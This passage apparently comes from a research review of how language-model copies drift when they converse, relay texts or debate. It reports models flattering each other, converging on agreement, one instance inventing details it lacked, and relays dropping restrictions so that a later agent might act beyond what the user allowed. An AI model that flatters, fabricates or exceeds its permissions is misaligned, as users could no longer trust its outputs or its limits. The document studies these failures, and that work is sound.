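A third view is that the direction of drift depends on the model's training, whereas the first two views each predict one direction for every model, either toward extremes or toward repetition and agreement. In the simple rule x(t+1) = a + s·x(t), training determines both a and s, and therefore the resting point a/(1 − s). Two models with different training could settle at opposite ends of the same scale, while repeated conversations between copies of one model should end in about the same place.

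### The debates

Ko and Geiping tested this idea with debates on 20 controversial topics, from the death penalty to New Year's resolutions. They set each debate in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and told each instance that it "intrinsically" believed in its side. Each debate opened with a neutral message about the topic.

Eight models debated themselves: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nemotron 3 Nano. All except Opus also debated other models. In a control condition, two instances of one model acted as neutral "discussants" of the same topics. Most of these models are small and cheap, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran for only 10 turns because of its cost, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models.

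### Where self-conversations end

Ko and Geiping converted every message into an embedding of 384 numbers. They subtracted the average embedding for the message's topic, so that two messages would not count as similar just because both were about zoos. A conversation's endpoint is the embedding of its last message.

To see how their measures work, imagine embeddings with only two numbers and debates on only two topics. Model A's self-conversations end at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and model B's end at (4, 1) and (4, −1). The basin separation score compares A's distance from the nearest other model with the spread of A's own endpoints:

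S(A) = d²(A, B) / W(A).

W(A), the average squared distance of A's endpoints from their midpoint, is 1 here. d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The four squared distances are 16, 20, 20 and 16, so d²(A, B) is 18 and A's score is 18.

The real scores were much lower:

| Model | Separation score | Spread across topics, last turn relative to first |
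|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.08 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.84 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 1.50 | 1.51 |

Ko and Geiping point out that every score is above 1, and they conclude that each model has its own region. But this score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups of points is the sum of their two spreads and the squared distance D² between their centers, so

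S(A) = 1 + (W(B) + D²) / W(A).

If B's endpoints were identical to A's, the score would be 2. Half of the models scored less than that, because Gemini Flash, the nearest neighbor of all the others, had very tightly packed endpoints. A low score isn't evidence that two models are separate, but it doesn't show that they overlap either, since in 384 dimensions two groups can be easy to tell apart even when their centers are close.

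Another measure, the silhouette score, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. Grouping the endpoints by model gave a score of 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The first score is statistically significant but small. The second is not very informative, because subtracting each topic's average had already removed most of what would make endpoints group by topic.

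The control runs are more convincing. When instances of the same model talked to each other as neutral discussants, the conversations still grouped by model, so the assigned roles did not create the pattern. Ko and Geiping also repeated some of the debates with three random seeds, and the repeats ended in similar regions of the embedding space. A second embedding model gave broadly the same results.

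These runs make it likely that the ending depends on the model, but they don't show that the conversations had settled. The debates were still moving away from their original topics when they ended. An attractor should also bring conversations from different starting points closer together, and this happened only with Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen. For the other five models, the endpoints were more spread out across topics than the first turns had been. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran longer self-conversations in which four models reached bliss and stayed there, which is better evidence of settling.

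### When two different models talk

The mixed conversations show whether one model can move another away from its usual ending. In the made-up example, A's self-conversation on the first topic ends at (0, 1) and B's ends at (4, 1). Suppose that when they debate each other, A ends at (1, 2) and B at (2, 2). Pair contraction measures how much closer together they are than before:

C = 1 − |m(A) − m(B)| / |s(A) − s(B)|,

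where s marks an endpoint from a self-conversation and m one from the mixed conversation. The two models were 4 apart and are now 1 apart, so C is 75%.

Partnerward pull measures how far a model has moved along the straight line toward its partner's usual endpoint:

α(A) = (m(A) − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|².

The dot means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. For A this gives (1, 1) · (4, 0) / 16 = 0.25, so A has moved a quarter of the way to B. The same calculation gives 0.5 for B. The dominance of A over B is α(B) − α(A) = 0.25, which is positive because B moved further toward A than A did toward B. Both models also moved up by 1, which neither measure of pull captures.

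Across 17 pairings, the two models ended an average of 23.6% closer together than in their self-conversations. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano ended 68.0% closer, while Grok and Gemini Flash ended 1.3% further apart. The reduction in distance was clearly above zero in 13 pairings, so most models affect each other, but they usually keep most of the distance between them.

Claude Haiku was the hardest to move, with an average pull of 0.266. It dominated all five of its partners, although its lead over Qwen was within the margin of error. GPT-4.1 nano was the easiest to move, at 0.665, but its only partner was GPT-4o mini, so this figure may reflect that pairing more than GPT-4.1 nano itself.

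The pull figures are probably too high, so contraction is the safer measure of influence. Suppose two models, A and B, ended their conversations at random points in the same region and had no influence on each other. A's self-conversation might end near one edge of the region. A new run would probably end nearer the middle, where B's endpoints also tend to be, and the formula would count the difference as movement toward B. The average pull would be about 0.5 for both models, but the average contraction would be about zero. Grok comes close to this pattern. Its average pull was 0.517, and all its endpoints counted as having moved toward its partner, but it ended no closer to Gemini Flash and only 2.3% closer to Claude Haiku.

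### Which habits pass to a partner

Embeddings don't show what changed in the text, so Ko and Geiping had another model, GPT-OSS-20B, score each message for traits such as agreement and flattery. The model is small and its scores are rough, but the transcripts show some of the same traits.

Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do the same. In a debate with Gemini Flash Lite about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether they had tested their consensus or were merely reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as a "critical metacognitive insight" and later accepted Haiku's description of how the two kept reaching agreement. Haiku's partners also copied its use of bold type and its talk of ending the conversation.

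Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen and GPT-4o mini. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini ended up exchanging compliments, each calling the other inspiring, and added little to the argument.

Some changes were common to nearly all the models. From the first turns to the last, average agreement rose from 0.279 to 0.688 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the share of rebuttal fell from 0.157 to 0.061. Even Grok went from slight disagreement (−0.123) to moderate agreement (0.358). This supports the view that conversations drift toward agreement, though the level of agreement differed between models.

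The change in assertiveness, or how hard a message presses the other side to accept its point, depended on the model. Assertiveness fell over time in five of the six models with reported figures, in most cases as the instances came to agree, but in Nemotron it rose from 0.648 to 0.752. In a Nemotron self-conversation about violent video games, the instances also grew more repetitive, moving from early talk of "evidence-based pillars" to slogans they repeated word for word.

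### Whether positions became more extreme

After each turn, Ko and Geiping had every instance rate six statements about the topic from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the conversation so far in its context. The statements included arguments for and against the proposal, as well as direct statements of support and opposition.

When the instances had no assigned sides, each model's conversations with itself leveled off at a different average. Grok stayed more supportive, and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint of 3. The models did not generally push their initial leanings further, as they should have if conversation always amplified small biases.

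These averages could hide some polarization, though, because they combine 20 topics. A model that moved from 3.5 to 5 on zoos and from 2.5 to 1 on the death penalty would average 3 before and after. Ruling this out would require checking whether the answers on each topic move further from 3.

When instances were assigned sides and argued against a different model, Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral answers, whichever side they were on. In some cases, GPT instances assigned to oppose a proposal became more supportive of it. These shifts show drift. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout, which doesn't show drift, because its stance was extreme but didn't escalate, and an instance that keeps to its assigned side is only following its instructions.

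A similar tone also didn't always mean agreement. The language of Grok's supporters and opponents became similar even though their positions stayed apart. Someone who looked only at the embeddings might have concluded that they had compromised.

### GPT-5.2's documents and Grok's word salad

The experiment in *models have some pretty funny attractor states* included stronger models but had no comparable measurements. It used five open-ended prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want," and ran each conversation for 30 turns. The experimenter read the transcripts and found that each leading model ended conversations in its own recognizable way.

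Instances of GPT-5.2 designed systems. In one conversation they drafted a career-planning document called a "Growth Contract" and revised it to version 3.1. Neither had the job details needed to fill it in, and each asked the other for them until one made some up. Instances of Grok 4.1 Fast ended up writing strings of invented words. Instances of Claude Opus 4.5 questioned each other's honesty, said goodbye and exchanged empty messages, until one remarked that "even the silence became a bit." They got stuck less than the other models did.

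The experimenter then used new instructions to try to keep GPT-5.2 from ending this way, but they changed what it talked about more than how it talked. A new system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) banned frameworks, version numbers, code, decision trees and discussion of AI. The instances began with an ordinary conversation about why busy days can feel alike. By turn 22, one was offering a menu of keywords that could be combined to choose different ten-minute tasks. At the end, they were writing rules for producing a rough paragraph. When the opening prompt also asked for a conversation about climbing, all three runs stayed on the subject, but the instances analyzed falls as chains of mechanical failures.

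Having one instance play a human user didn't prevent the usual endings either. Grok's conversation went from spreadsheet tips to fantasy football and video-game bosses, mostly in capital letters. Claude's ended in a long goodbye in which the simulated user closed the laptop.

One commenter suspected that the system prompt had shaped the Claude Opus 4.5 results. The experimenter reported using "You are a helpful assistant," but in the transcripts the instances seemed to know at once that they were two AIs. The commenter wondered whether the experimenter had used another prompt that was in the code but apparently switched off. If so, Opus's preoccupation with AI and honesty may partly reflect its instructions. Another reader thought the five openings sounded "vaguely hippie-ish" and might invite spiritual replies. That could explain why several models turned mystical, but not why GPT-5.2 answered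 the same openings with planning documents.

### When Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject

In *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?*, Sotala (2025) describes a conversation in which two instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke out of their own pattern. For seven messages, they discussed what it is like to be a language model and pointed out each other's verbal habits. In the eighth, one wrote that the exchange had become "almost too comfortable" and suggested writing a story instead. They wrote one about two damaged AIs that another system is slowly digesting. Then they thanked each other, exchanged single dots, and eventually sent empty messages.

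Sotala reran the conversation from the eighth message. In two reruns with extended reasoning, where the model writes out its thinking before replying, the instances again turned to storytelling. Without extended reasoning, two of three reruns reached a story a few messages later. In the third, one instance said, "We are conscious right now," and the other soon described itself as "alive in a way that feels almost painful in its intensity." Their conversation wound down without changing subject. So the same model, given the same first seven messages, could either escalate or change course, but six runs are too few to estimate how often it does each.

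Sotala guessed that this habit came from training for coding, because a coding agent has to notice when an approach isn't working and try another. Training against flattery might also have produced it, but the written reasoning was about moving on, not about avoiding flattery. Nobody has tested either explanation.

Other Claude models of the same generation behave similarly, and their conversations show that a model can notice it is in a loop without getting out of it. The Sonnet 4.5 instance talking with Grok warned of "pattern-lock," but their conversation still ended in wave emoji. In Ko and Geiping's debate between two Claude Haiku instances about New Year's resolutions, the offers to "gently interrupt this pattern" themselves became repetitive.

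The conversation itself may also have prompted the change of subject. When one commenter had Kimi K2 write the eighth message instead of Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 also proposed a change of direction. The first seven messages were full of remarks about habits and how to break them, which may have been enough to lead either model to propose a change.

### How training moves the resting place

Comparing finished models can't show that training causes the differences, because the models also differ in size, design and data. Comparing versions of OLMo saved during training comes closer to a controlled test. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the conversations fell into verbatim loops. After the next stage, direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the instances told stories that moved forward. Early in the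 reinforcement learning that followed, they discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid, but by step 2,300 their conversations mostly ended in serene fragments.

These versions come from two variants of OLMo, and the experimenter ran only about five conversations with each. Even so, the endings changed while the prompts stayed the same. The differences between generations of Claude also suggest that training can change where conversations settle, so neither extreme nor bland endings are inevitable. The released versions of OLMo talked about varied subjects and showed no consistent end state, so not every model has a single characteristic ending.

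Different endings don't disprove amplification. If s is above 1 in every model and each model has a different small bias, every conversation will escalate, but different models will move toward different extremes. The two views disagree about whether s is below 1, and the most direct evidence on that point is that stances leveled off when the instances had no assigned sides.

The third view would be more useful if it could predict where a conversation will settle. A researcher could send a model single messages with different amounts of flattery and measure the flattery in its replies. If messages at 0.2 drew replies averaging 0.34, and messages at 0.8 drew replies averaging 0.76, then s would be 0.7 and a would be 0.2. Self-conversations should then settle at 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. If they kept rising past that point, the earlier messages would have to be adding to the effect of the latest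 one.

GPT-4o shows why this prediction could fail. One reader of the attractor-states post ran about 30 self-conversations with slightly different open-ended prompts, and most ended in repeated bullet points about technology and AI. Another reader connected an ordinary GPT-4o instance to one that had already taken on a mystical persona, and the two wrote to each other about stillness and sanctuary. This reader reported that such personas reliably lead to exchanges like this but rarely appear in test setups.

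The straight-line rule allows only one resting place, but an S-shaped rule can describe a model with two. If replies stay mild when the incoming message is mild but become much stronger once it passes some threshold, conversations that start below the threshold settle at a low level and those that start above it settle at a high one. Tests that begin only with ordinary prompts could then miss the high resting place, as those 30 conversations with GPT-4o did.

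## Whether messages are distorted as they pass along a relay

Relays are the simplest place to look for resting points, because each hop drops the earlier context. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether relayed texts move toward a resting point and whether that point is extreme, largely because they gave the instances different amounts of freedom.

### How to locate a resting point

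Earlier experiments had passed texts along relays of language models, but in 2024 Perez and colleagues introduced a way to estimate where the texts settle. They tested six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. They picked 20 starting texts that varied widely in toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length in characters. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely a text is to be rude or disrespectful. Positivity runs from −1 to 1 and comes from ratings of individual words. Difficulty is roughly the years of schooling a reader needs. For each model, task and starting text, the team ran five relays of 50 hops and measured all four properties at every hop.

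They then fitted a straight line through the results:

final value = I + s·initial value.

If s is 0, the starting text has no influence on where the relay ends. If s is 1 and I is 0, the relay leaves the property unchanged on average. If s is between 0 and 1, running the whole relay repeatedly would bring every text to the attractor's position, I/(1 − s), and the attractor's strength is 1 − s.

Suppose texts that start with a positivity of −0.8 end at 0.32 on average, and texts that start at 0.8 end at 0.48. The gap has shrunk from 1.6 to 0.16, so s is 0.1 and I is 0.4. The resting point is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, and the strength is 0.9.

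This s covers all 50 hops, whereas the s in x(t+1) = a + s·x(t) covers only one. If every hop shrinks the distance to the resting point by the same proportion, each leaves about 95.5% of it, since 0.955⁵⁰ is about 0.1. A text at −0.8 would then move only to about −0.74 in its first hop. But the line would look the same if all the change happened in the first hop, so the strength doesn't measure how fast a relay drifts.

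To check the method, Perez and colleagues fitted the line to only the first 10 hops and compared its predictions with the texts at hop 50. The texts had moved in the predicted directions, though the researchers judged the match by eye.

Every combination of model, task and property tested had an attractor, but this criterion is easy to meet because any slope between −1 and 1 counts as one. Even faithful paraphrases could produce a slope slightly below 1, because texts picked for their extreme scores owe part of those scores to measurement error, which a paraphrase would probably not reproduce. The strength of an attractor is therefore more informative than its existence.

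### What looser instructions do

Of the three tasks, continuing a text produced the strongest attractors, rephrasing it produced the weakest, and taking inspiration from it fell in between. The difference in strength between continuing and rephrasing was probably between 0.22 and 0.42. The task format may explain part of this difference, because an instance that continues a text outputs only the new part, so the original wording is gone after one hop.

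One test started from an angry message to a former friend, whom the writer called an "ignorant, arrogant, hypocritical blow-hard." After GPT-3.5 had rephrased it 50 times, the message was calmer but still ended the friendship. When the model instead used each text as inspiration for the next, the 50th was an essay on authentic relationships. When it continued each text, the 50th was a eulogy that included the words "your spirit will forever be alive in our hearts."

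The three tasks differ in more than how much freedom they give the model, so Perez and colleagues also varied freedom alone. They asked Llama 3 8B to write a text inspired by the one it received, and varied the changes they asked for from "very minor" to "radical." The more change they allowed, the stronger the attractors became for every property except length. Similarly, when *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeated another group's telephone game without the instruction to be as accurate as possible, the messages lost their meaning faster.

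Toxicity fell quickly to nearly zero. Most ordinary text scores close to zero, so this looks more like a return to normal than an escalation, even though zero is an end of the scale. The eulogy is harder to classify because it isn't toxic but is far more effusive than the message it replaced, rather like the gratitude in the early Claude 4 self-conversations. Positivity settled about 0.3 higher when the instances continued a text or took inspiration from it than when they rephrased it. A relay can therefore move toward a harmless extreme on one scale and a moderate value on another.

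The versions of Mixtral and Llama 3 70B trained as assistants had stronger attractors for toxicity and weaker ones for difficulty than the base versions. They also settled on shorter texts. This supports the view that training determines where a chain ends, although the differences for positivity were small.

A model's output after one hop can be a poor guide to its output later in a relay. In relays from one of the 20 starting texts, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after the first hop, but by the ninth hop Llama's was much less toxic. This comparison covers one starting text and five runs per model, so it shows only that such reversals are possible. Someone choosing a model for a long pipeline would still need to test it at that length.

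### Relays with more than one end

The method can mislead when a model has two resting points, because a straight line allows only one. Suppose half of a model's relays end at a positivity of −0.8 and the other half at 0.8, regardless of where they began. The fitted line would be flat at 0, and the method would identify a perfect attractor there, although no relay ends at that value. Now suppose that every text with a negative starting value ends at −0.8 and every text with a positive one ends at 0.8. If the starting values were spread evenly over the scale, the slope would be 1.2, and the method would identify no attractor.

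Positivity scores split into two clusters in both sizes of Llama 3, but formed one cluster in the other models. The scoring tool may exaggerate this split because it adds up the ratings of positive and negative words and then squeezes the total onto its scale, so long texts tend to score near one end or the other.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) treats every possible sentence as a state and every rephrasing as a move from one state to another. In this framework, all relays approach the same long-run mix of sentences only if there is just one set of sentences that a relay can enter but never leave, and the relay does not cycle through that set in a fixed rhythm. Language models are not guaranteed to meet either condition.

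In their experiments, when small models always chose the most probable next token, most relays soon got stuck on one sentence or a short loop. Qwen 2.5 7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue," while Llama 3.1 8B alternated between a sentence saying that a story commences and one saying that a narrative begins. When the models chose tokens with some randomness, they produced many more distinct sentences over 50 hops, so a relay's wording can keep changing even after its meaning has settled.

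### Whether newer models end at moderate values

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran 100-hop relays with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and repeated each 100 times. Each instance had to share "the important parts" of what it received with the next agent. This task leaves more freedom than rephrasing, because the instance decides what is important, but less than writing something new.

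One experiment used ten texts that made the same claims about artificial sweeteners and weight, with wording that ranged from "speculative" to "mathematical fact." The texts started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 hops they had converged on about 4.4 from above and below, which is good evidence for an attractor at a moderate level of assertiveness.

Other properties behaved differently. Five posts about a new job, each more emotional than the last, all became calmer, but their final average emotion ratings ranged from 1.1 to 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. The second most emotional post ended up calmer than the second least emotional one. In another experiment, angry posts stayed angry in 94% of relays and joyful posts stayed joyful in 89%. The relays therefore mostly preserved whether the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, even over 100 hops.

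A balanced text about data privacy presented three points of view, and on average fewer than one survived the relay. The instances wrote instead about "frameworks" and "pillars," and this language increased gradually throughout the relay and was still increasing at the end. GPT-5.2 showed a similar habit when its conversations with itself turned into planning documents. The text became only slightly more one-sided, however, with a model's rating of how strongly it argued for a position rising from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 5.

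A change of instruction could alter the emotion in a message more than all the hops before it. After 100 hops, 96% of the anxious posts still read as anxious. When Ghafouri and Ferrara then asked one more instance to share the message with a human reader, the figure fell to 27%, and most of the posts now expressed hope.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the moderate result for certainty. Five models paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, then paraphrased their own output, for up to five passes. In one example, a report offered lung disease as a possible explanation for a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the sentences more certain than the originals after one pass, and 40% after five. The share of sentences that became less certain barely grew in any model.

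These results may show different parts of the same movement toward a moderate level of certainty. The researchers picked half of the medical sentences because they contained hedges, so many started well below that level. Hedged texts became more assertive in the sweetener relays too. Belem and colleagues also counted how many sentences had become more certain, not by how much, and that number can rise even if each sentence stops at a moderate level. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first pass. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite also strengthened about 20% of the findings that were already confident, so they may settle at a higher level of certainty than Gemini 3 Flash. Relays of 50 or 100 hops with the same sentences would show whether certainty levels off.

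### How facts get lost

A relay can distort facts even when its tone stays moderate. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. Another model then broke each result into claims and checked them against the original. Translation through French, German or Dutch preserved the facts best, and translation through Thai lost them fastest.

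In one Thai relay, the original news report was about a lorry driver fined after his load fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. By the tenth round, the story was about a bus fined $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. The story became more dramatic, but one example can't show that relays generally add drama.

When the researchers combined two models and four intermediate languages, only about 5% of the claims were accurate after ten rounds, which left little room for a further drop, and 4% were accurate after 100. In the Gemini relays, by contrast, a news article with 26 tracked facts lost about two-thirds of them in the first 20 hops and then stayed at around nine. It also shrank from 195 words to about 50. The city's name always survived, but most quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared within a few hops. Readers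 nonetheless found texts that had been through these relays more credible than the originals.

Mohamed and colleagues found that more facts survived as the prompt became stricter. They compared a bare request to translate with a prompt that also asked for the full meaning, and with one that prohibited adding, omitting or changing any detail.

Lowering the temperature almost to 0 also helped. Accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, whereas at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. Distortion almost stopped in this test, although Mohamed and colleagues call it unavoidable.

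A low temperature doesn't remove a bias, however. When Belem and colleagues set it to 0, so that their models always chose the most probable token, the paraphrases changed the level of certainty more often, mostly by raising it. A low temperature makes random mistakes rarer, but if the most probable wording is slightly too confident, the model will choose it every time.

Asking the models to preserve certainty removed the average drift, since they became about as likely to weaken a scientific claim as to strengthen it. But around 40% of the rewrites still changed the claim's strength, so individual messages remained unreliable.

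### Exact copying and difficult edits

Strong models can pass facts along almost perfectly if that is all they have to do. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote short work briefs that each contained twelve invented facts, such as a task's owner, its deadline and what was forbidden. Each brief went through six hops, and every instance had to reissue the whole brief. The instances used one of five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every name and number exact, and three kinds of structured list, including JSON (a common data format) with the same six headings every time. After each hop, another instance answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program checked the answers.

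DeepSeek V4 Flash preserved at least 97.3% of the facts over six hops in every format. When instructed to be exact in prose, it preserved all of them and used about a quarter fewer tokens than with JSON. Giving each instance the extra task of saying which item was most urgent and why changed the results by less than two percentage points.

A much smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, preserved between 61% and 82% of the facts, and the format now mattered. Exact prose retained 96% after the first hop and 82% after the sixth. JSON retained 80% after the first hop, because the small model had trouble converting prose into JSON, but it lost just 5 points over the next five hops. At those rates, JSON would overtake exact prose after nine or ten hops, though Zeng didn't run relays that long. JSON's fixed headings may slow the loss by giving each fact its own place.

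The two models differ in family and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. The briefs also came from templates. Even so, the experiment shows that information can pass through many instances without decaying.

Stronger models than DeepSeek V4 Flash lost far more content when the task was harder. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. They gave each model pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, one instance split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, and another merged them back in date order. After ten such pairs, or 20 hops, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost about 25% of the content on average. This is roughly 1.4% per hop, although the loss came from a few severe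 errors and was not evenly spread.

These instructions gave the models little freedom over content, so freedom can't explain the losses. Zeng suggests that heavy loss requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content, and the edits do transform it. The type of document also matters, since most models handled Python code with almost no loss. Laban and colleagues gave four models tools for editing files and running code, but the tools didn't help.

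Early scores again predicted final scores poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two hops, 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48% and 64% after 20. If each later pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first, they would have finished at about 41% and 39%. Losses therefore slowed in both models, but much more in Kimi K2.5. The test repeated some edits to reach 20 hops, which may explain part of the slowdown. These models are no longer the best available, so current ones may lose less.

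### Whether later instances repair errors

An instance further down a relay could notice a mistake and correct it. Zeng tested this by splitting a relay into two versions after the third hop and, in one of them, replacing the name of the task's owner with a plausible name that appeared nowhere in the brief. Each version then ran for three more hops.

The wrong name survived to the end of 83–100% of the relays, depending on the format. Where Zeng left the correct name in place, it survived about as often. The instances copied whichever name they received. The error caused no detectable loss among the other eleven facts, although in free prose the data can't rule out a loss of up to 13 points.

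This result doesn't show that instances never repair errors, because nothing else in the brief contradicted the wrong name, and even a careful human reader could not have caught it. The test also used only the small Qwen model. A better test would use strong models and introduce errors that a reader could detect from the message itself, such as a total that doesn't match its parts or a deadline before the start date. It should also include errors in details that other facts depend on, because one wrong date could shift a whole schedule. If a relay drops or alters a restriction, a later agent may do something the user never allowed.

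### What would settle where relays end

How far a message drifts in a relay depends mainly on how much freedom the instructions give the model at each step. How garbled it gets also depends on the difficulty of the task and the strength of the model. Loose instructions pull texts toward particular endpoints, but the endpoints measured are mostly moderate or harmless, which counts against the idea that repetition always produces extremes. However, the loosest instructions have been tested thoroughly only on models from 2024. In newer relays, models were told to summarize, paraphrase, edit or exactly copy the text.

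A decisive experiment would run current models on the inspiration and continuation tasks for several hundred hops. Some relays would start above the suspected resting point for traits such as hostility, certainty and appetite for risk, and others below it. A third group would start at the resting point, to see whether they stay there. The researchers would need to look at the full distribution of final texts, since an average can hide two clusters.

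They would also need a baseline for "extreme." *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) summarizes the theory of iterated learning, which predicts that if each learner in a chain sees only the previous one's output, the chain drifts toward what the learners already expected. A rough measure of a language model's expectations is what it writes on the same subject with no message to work from. Suppose such texts average 3 out of 10 for hostility. If relays that start at 1 and at 8 both end near 3, the relay has only replaced the message with the model's usual habits. If both end near 7, repetition has pushed the model well beyond those habits, as the amplification view predicts.

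## Whether debate between copies makes positions more extreme

Relayed texts mostly settled at moderate or harmless values, but an instance in a relay has no position of its own to defend. In a debate, each instance has already given an answer, which stays in its context alongside the others' arguments. Debate could move the instances' positions further apart, move them all toward the same extreme, or leave them unchanged.

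Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, introduced the usual procedure to improve reasoning and reduce invented facts by having instances check one another's work. Several instances answer the same question separately. A script then pastes each instance's answer and reasoning into the others' contexts and prompts them for an updated response. This repeats for a few rounds, and the most common final answer becomes the group's answer. Unlike in Ko and Geiping's setup, nobody assigns sides, so the instances disagree only where their first answers differed.

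Two rounds of debate between three instances of ChatGPT raised accuracy on arithmetic problems to 81.8%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote without debate. The instances almost always converged on one answer. Du and colleagues found them "agreeable," and prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

Agreement of this kind differs from extremity, and both differ from error. Suppose three instances rate a proposal from −3 to +3 and start at 0, 1 and 2. If they all end at 1, the group is unanimous but no more extreme than before, whereas if they all end at 3, it is both unanimous and extreme. If they end at −3, 0 and 3, two of them have become extreme and the group has split. Whether a group is wrong depends on the merits of the proposal, so even a unanimous, moderate group can be wrong.

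### How quickly debates settle

Instances often change their answers even when nobody argues with them. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five instances of GPT-4o answer 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions, then examined the questions on which the instances disagreed. On those questions, 37% of answers changed when each instance reconsidered alone, and 47% changed when it also saw the others' answers. Of the answers that stayed the same when reconsidered alone, 29% switched to a peer's answer. Counting every change as persuasion would therefore greatly overstate the effect of debate. The rate of change without peers varies widely between models, from 12% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus.

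Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, built this comparison into a longer experiment. Three copies of a small open model debated questions about facts, values and safety. In a control condition, the same instances reconsidered for the same number of turns without seeing one another's responses. On 600 of the questions, the researchers continued for twelve turns:

| Measure | Qwen 3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
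|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with no change of answer after turn 1, debating | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| The same, reconsidering alone | 80% | 14% | 67% |
| Unanimous at turn 12 after initial disagreement, debating | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| The same, reconsidering alone | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

Debate produces near-total agreement, usually at once. Debate only partly explains why answers stopped changing, since Qwen's answers mostly stayed the same even when its instances worked alone. But it did mostly stop Llama groups from changing their answers, which they otherwise kept doing. Between turns 6 and 11, the debating instances wrote about eight million tokens, but the results changed by only half a percentage point.

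Groups usually settled on the answer that had the most support at the start. When a group began with a 2–1 split and ended unanimous after three rounds, the original majority won 73–83% of the time. In the experiment with GPT-4o, the researchers varied how many of an instance's four peers gave the right answer. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peers, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The largest increase came with the second correct peer, when wrong answers no longer had a majority.

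Instances also tend to decide before they argue, so the written argument in a debate transcript often elaborates a choice the instance has already made. Batra and colleagues took replies in which an instance had changed its answer, deleted the reasoning, and forced the instance to answer immediately after reading its peers' replies. In Qwen, the forced answer matched the changed one in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when the instance had changed its answer while working alone. The gap was as clear in Gemma but smaller in Llama.

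An instance is also more likely to choose an answer that is labeled as its own. The researchers swapped the labels on two responses, so that a peer's text appeared to be the instance's own earlier answer. This multiplied the odds of the instance choosing that text's answer over the other by about two to four, depending on the model. Moving the text to a different place in the prompt had almost no effect. This preference for answers labeled as its own helps explain why an instance stops changing its position.

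### What unanimous agreement is worth

Three people who reach the same conclusion separately provide more evidence than one person whom two others have copied. To measure the difference, Batra and colleagues calculated the effective number of independent voters,

n_eff = 3/(1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the instances' correctness. If their errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the group counts as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and the group counts as one. This follows from the formula for the variance of an average of correlated guesses, with n set to 3.

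Suppose that each instance is right on 80% of questions. If their errors were independent, any two of them would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions. Now suppose that they are both right on 78.4%. The correlation is the excess over 64%, divided by the largest excess possible:

ρ = (0.784 − 0.64)/(0.80 − 0.64) = 0.9.

The effective number of voters is then 3/2.8, or about 1.07.

After three turns of debate, all three models scored 1.07. Control groups, whose instances reconsidered alone, scored between 1.27 and 1.62. Even these scores were well below the 3 expected from three independent voters, partly because some questions are easy or hard for every copy. On questions where the instances had initially disagreed, the debating groups fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve turns, while the control groups stayed between 1.70 and 2.10.

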